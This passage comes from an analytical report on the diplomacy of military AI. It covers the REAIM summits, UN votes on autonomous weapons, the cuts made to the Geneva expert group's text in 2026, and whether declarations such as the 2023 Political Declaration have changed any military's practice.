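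The REAIM texts became more specific as the great powers dropped out. About 60 countries, including China, accepted the short call to action from the Hague summit. China declined the longer document from Seoul. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only about a third of the countries present signed, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). The summit's final text, "Pathways to Action", recommends that militaries document how they reach decisions when they use automated weapons, to establish who was accountable, as heise online's *Artificial Intelligence* reports.

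Delegates quoted in Dawn blamed the low number partly on tension between the United States and its European allies. A Chinese commentator named Jin offers other reasons in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. He thinks the United States prefers rules it can write with its allies and wants to keep its freedom of action, and that China doubted vague phrases such as "responsible use". Vagueness can't fully explain China's refusal, since China accepted an even vaguer text in 2023.

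In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI that affirmed that international law applies to such systems and requested governments' views. The United States and China both voted for it. In 2025, the United States voted against the follow-up resolution, which also called for informal talks in Geneva, and against a separate resolution on nuclear command.

The votes on autonomous weapons show the same American reversal. Electe's *The Treaty That Explains Everything*, a newsletter, notes that the United States supported two earlier resolutions but opposed the third in 2025. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted 156 states in favour that year. In October 2026, 163 states voted in favour, five voted against and nine abstained, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. China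 abstained, and Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP that it maintains a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

### How the practices fell out of the Geneva text

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members, restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its expert group spent three years drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) includes several of the patrol boat's practices. States would test weapons in realistic simulations of their operating environment, train operators and commanders, and take steps against bias in data.

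The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chairman's remarks to a later preparatory meeting. On the last day, American and Russian diplomats pushed through extensive cuts. They removed requirements that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that people review military targets identified by AI before a strike, 谭 writes. Both delegations brought about ten lawyers each, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

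This account reached Chinese readers through a state news agency with an interest in embarrassing Washington, but Human Rights Watch, which followed the talks, describes similar cuts. Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»* reports that, in the group's view, the final text also lost references to design and development, and to whether people can explain and trace what a weapon did. The text still recognises that human judgement and control are necessary for complying with the laws of war. Some of the missing wording had been in dispute for months. In January, participants in informal consultations complained that language on predictability, traceability and reliability was gone, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group. Part of it must have returned before the final cuts.

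The American position is odd, because several of the deleted requirements resemble those in Directive 3000.09. Officials may have expected the new directive to drop them. They may also prefer national rules, which Washington can change by itself. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a blog that relays The Guardian, reports that the United States largely wants each state to impose its own controls in line with the laws of war.

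The convention's review conference, held every five years, met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by objecting to observers, including the European Union. A majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol, while the United States had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. Under the draft at about two in the morning, states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

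Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* cites diplomats quoted by The Guardian, who said that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks while the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept. The same report lists China among the countries that supported a new protocol or were ready to consider one. China risked little by taking this position, since it could expect Russia to refuse.

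American delegates in Geneva also said that Trump and Xi had talked that week about the need for human control over autonomous weapons. This fits Bessent's account of their meeting in Shenzhen, but both accounts come from the US government.

The expert group has a mandate for 2027 and 2028 and is due to recommend in 2028 whether its text should become a binding protocol, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The Pentagon's new command should be months old by then. The US Army plans to speed up delivery of several autonomous systems by the 2028 budget year, so the first large purchases will probably come before any international standard.

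### Has any declaration changed what a military does?

There is very little evidence that an international declaration has changed a military's own policy. In the American case, domestic policy shaped the declaration. The Pentagon wrote its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, and the Political Declaration of 2023 turned much of existing American policy into advice for other countries.

Britain is a slightly better example. In November 2024, a year after endorsing the declaration, its defence ministry published detailed instructions for making military AI dependable, which required testing and gave duties to named officials. But the ministry had announced the underlying policy in 2022, so it might well have issued the instructions anyway.

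Endorsement did not prevent the United States from weakening its testing. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon office that oversees operational tests to cut its staff by about half. He said this would save money and remove duplication, and the armed services still run their own tests. But the office exists to give Congress and the defense secretary an assessment independent of the people who want to buy the weapon, and it now has fewer staff to do that.

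No public document links China's endorsement in The Hague to a change in how its forces test or use AI. China could have made such a change in secret, as could Russia, which has endorsed nothing. Binding rules do not guarantee good practice either. The duty to review new weapons is almost 50 years old, yet only a minority of the countries bound by it are known to review them regularly.

The revised Directive 3000.09 may provide better evidence. If the Pentagon keeps the requirements for realistic testing and retesting, its earlier promises may have helped officials defend them, though habit and the military's own interest in weapons that work would explain the decision just as well. If the Pentagon drops the requirements, the Political Declaration will have failed to restrain even the government that wrote it.
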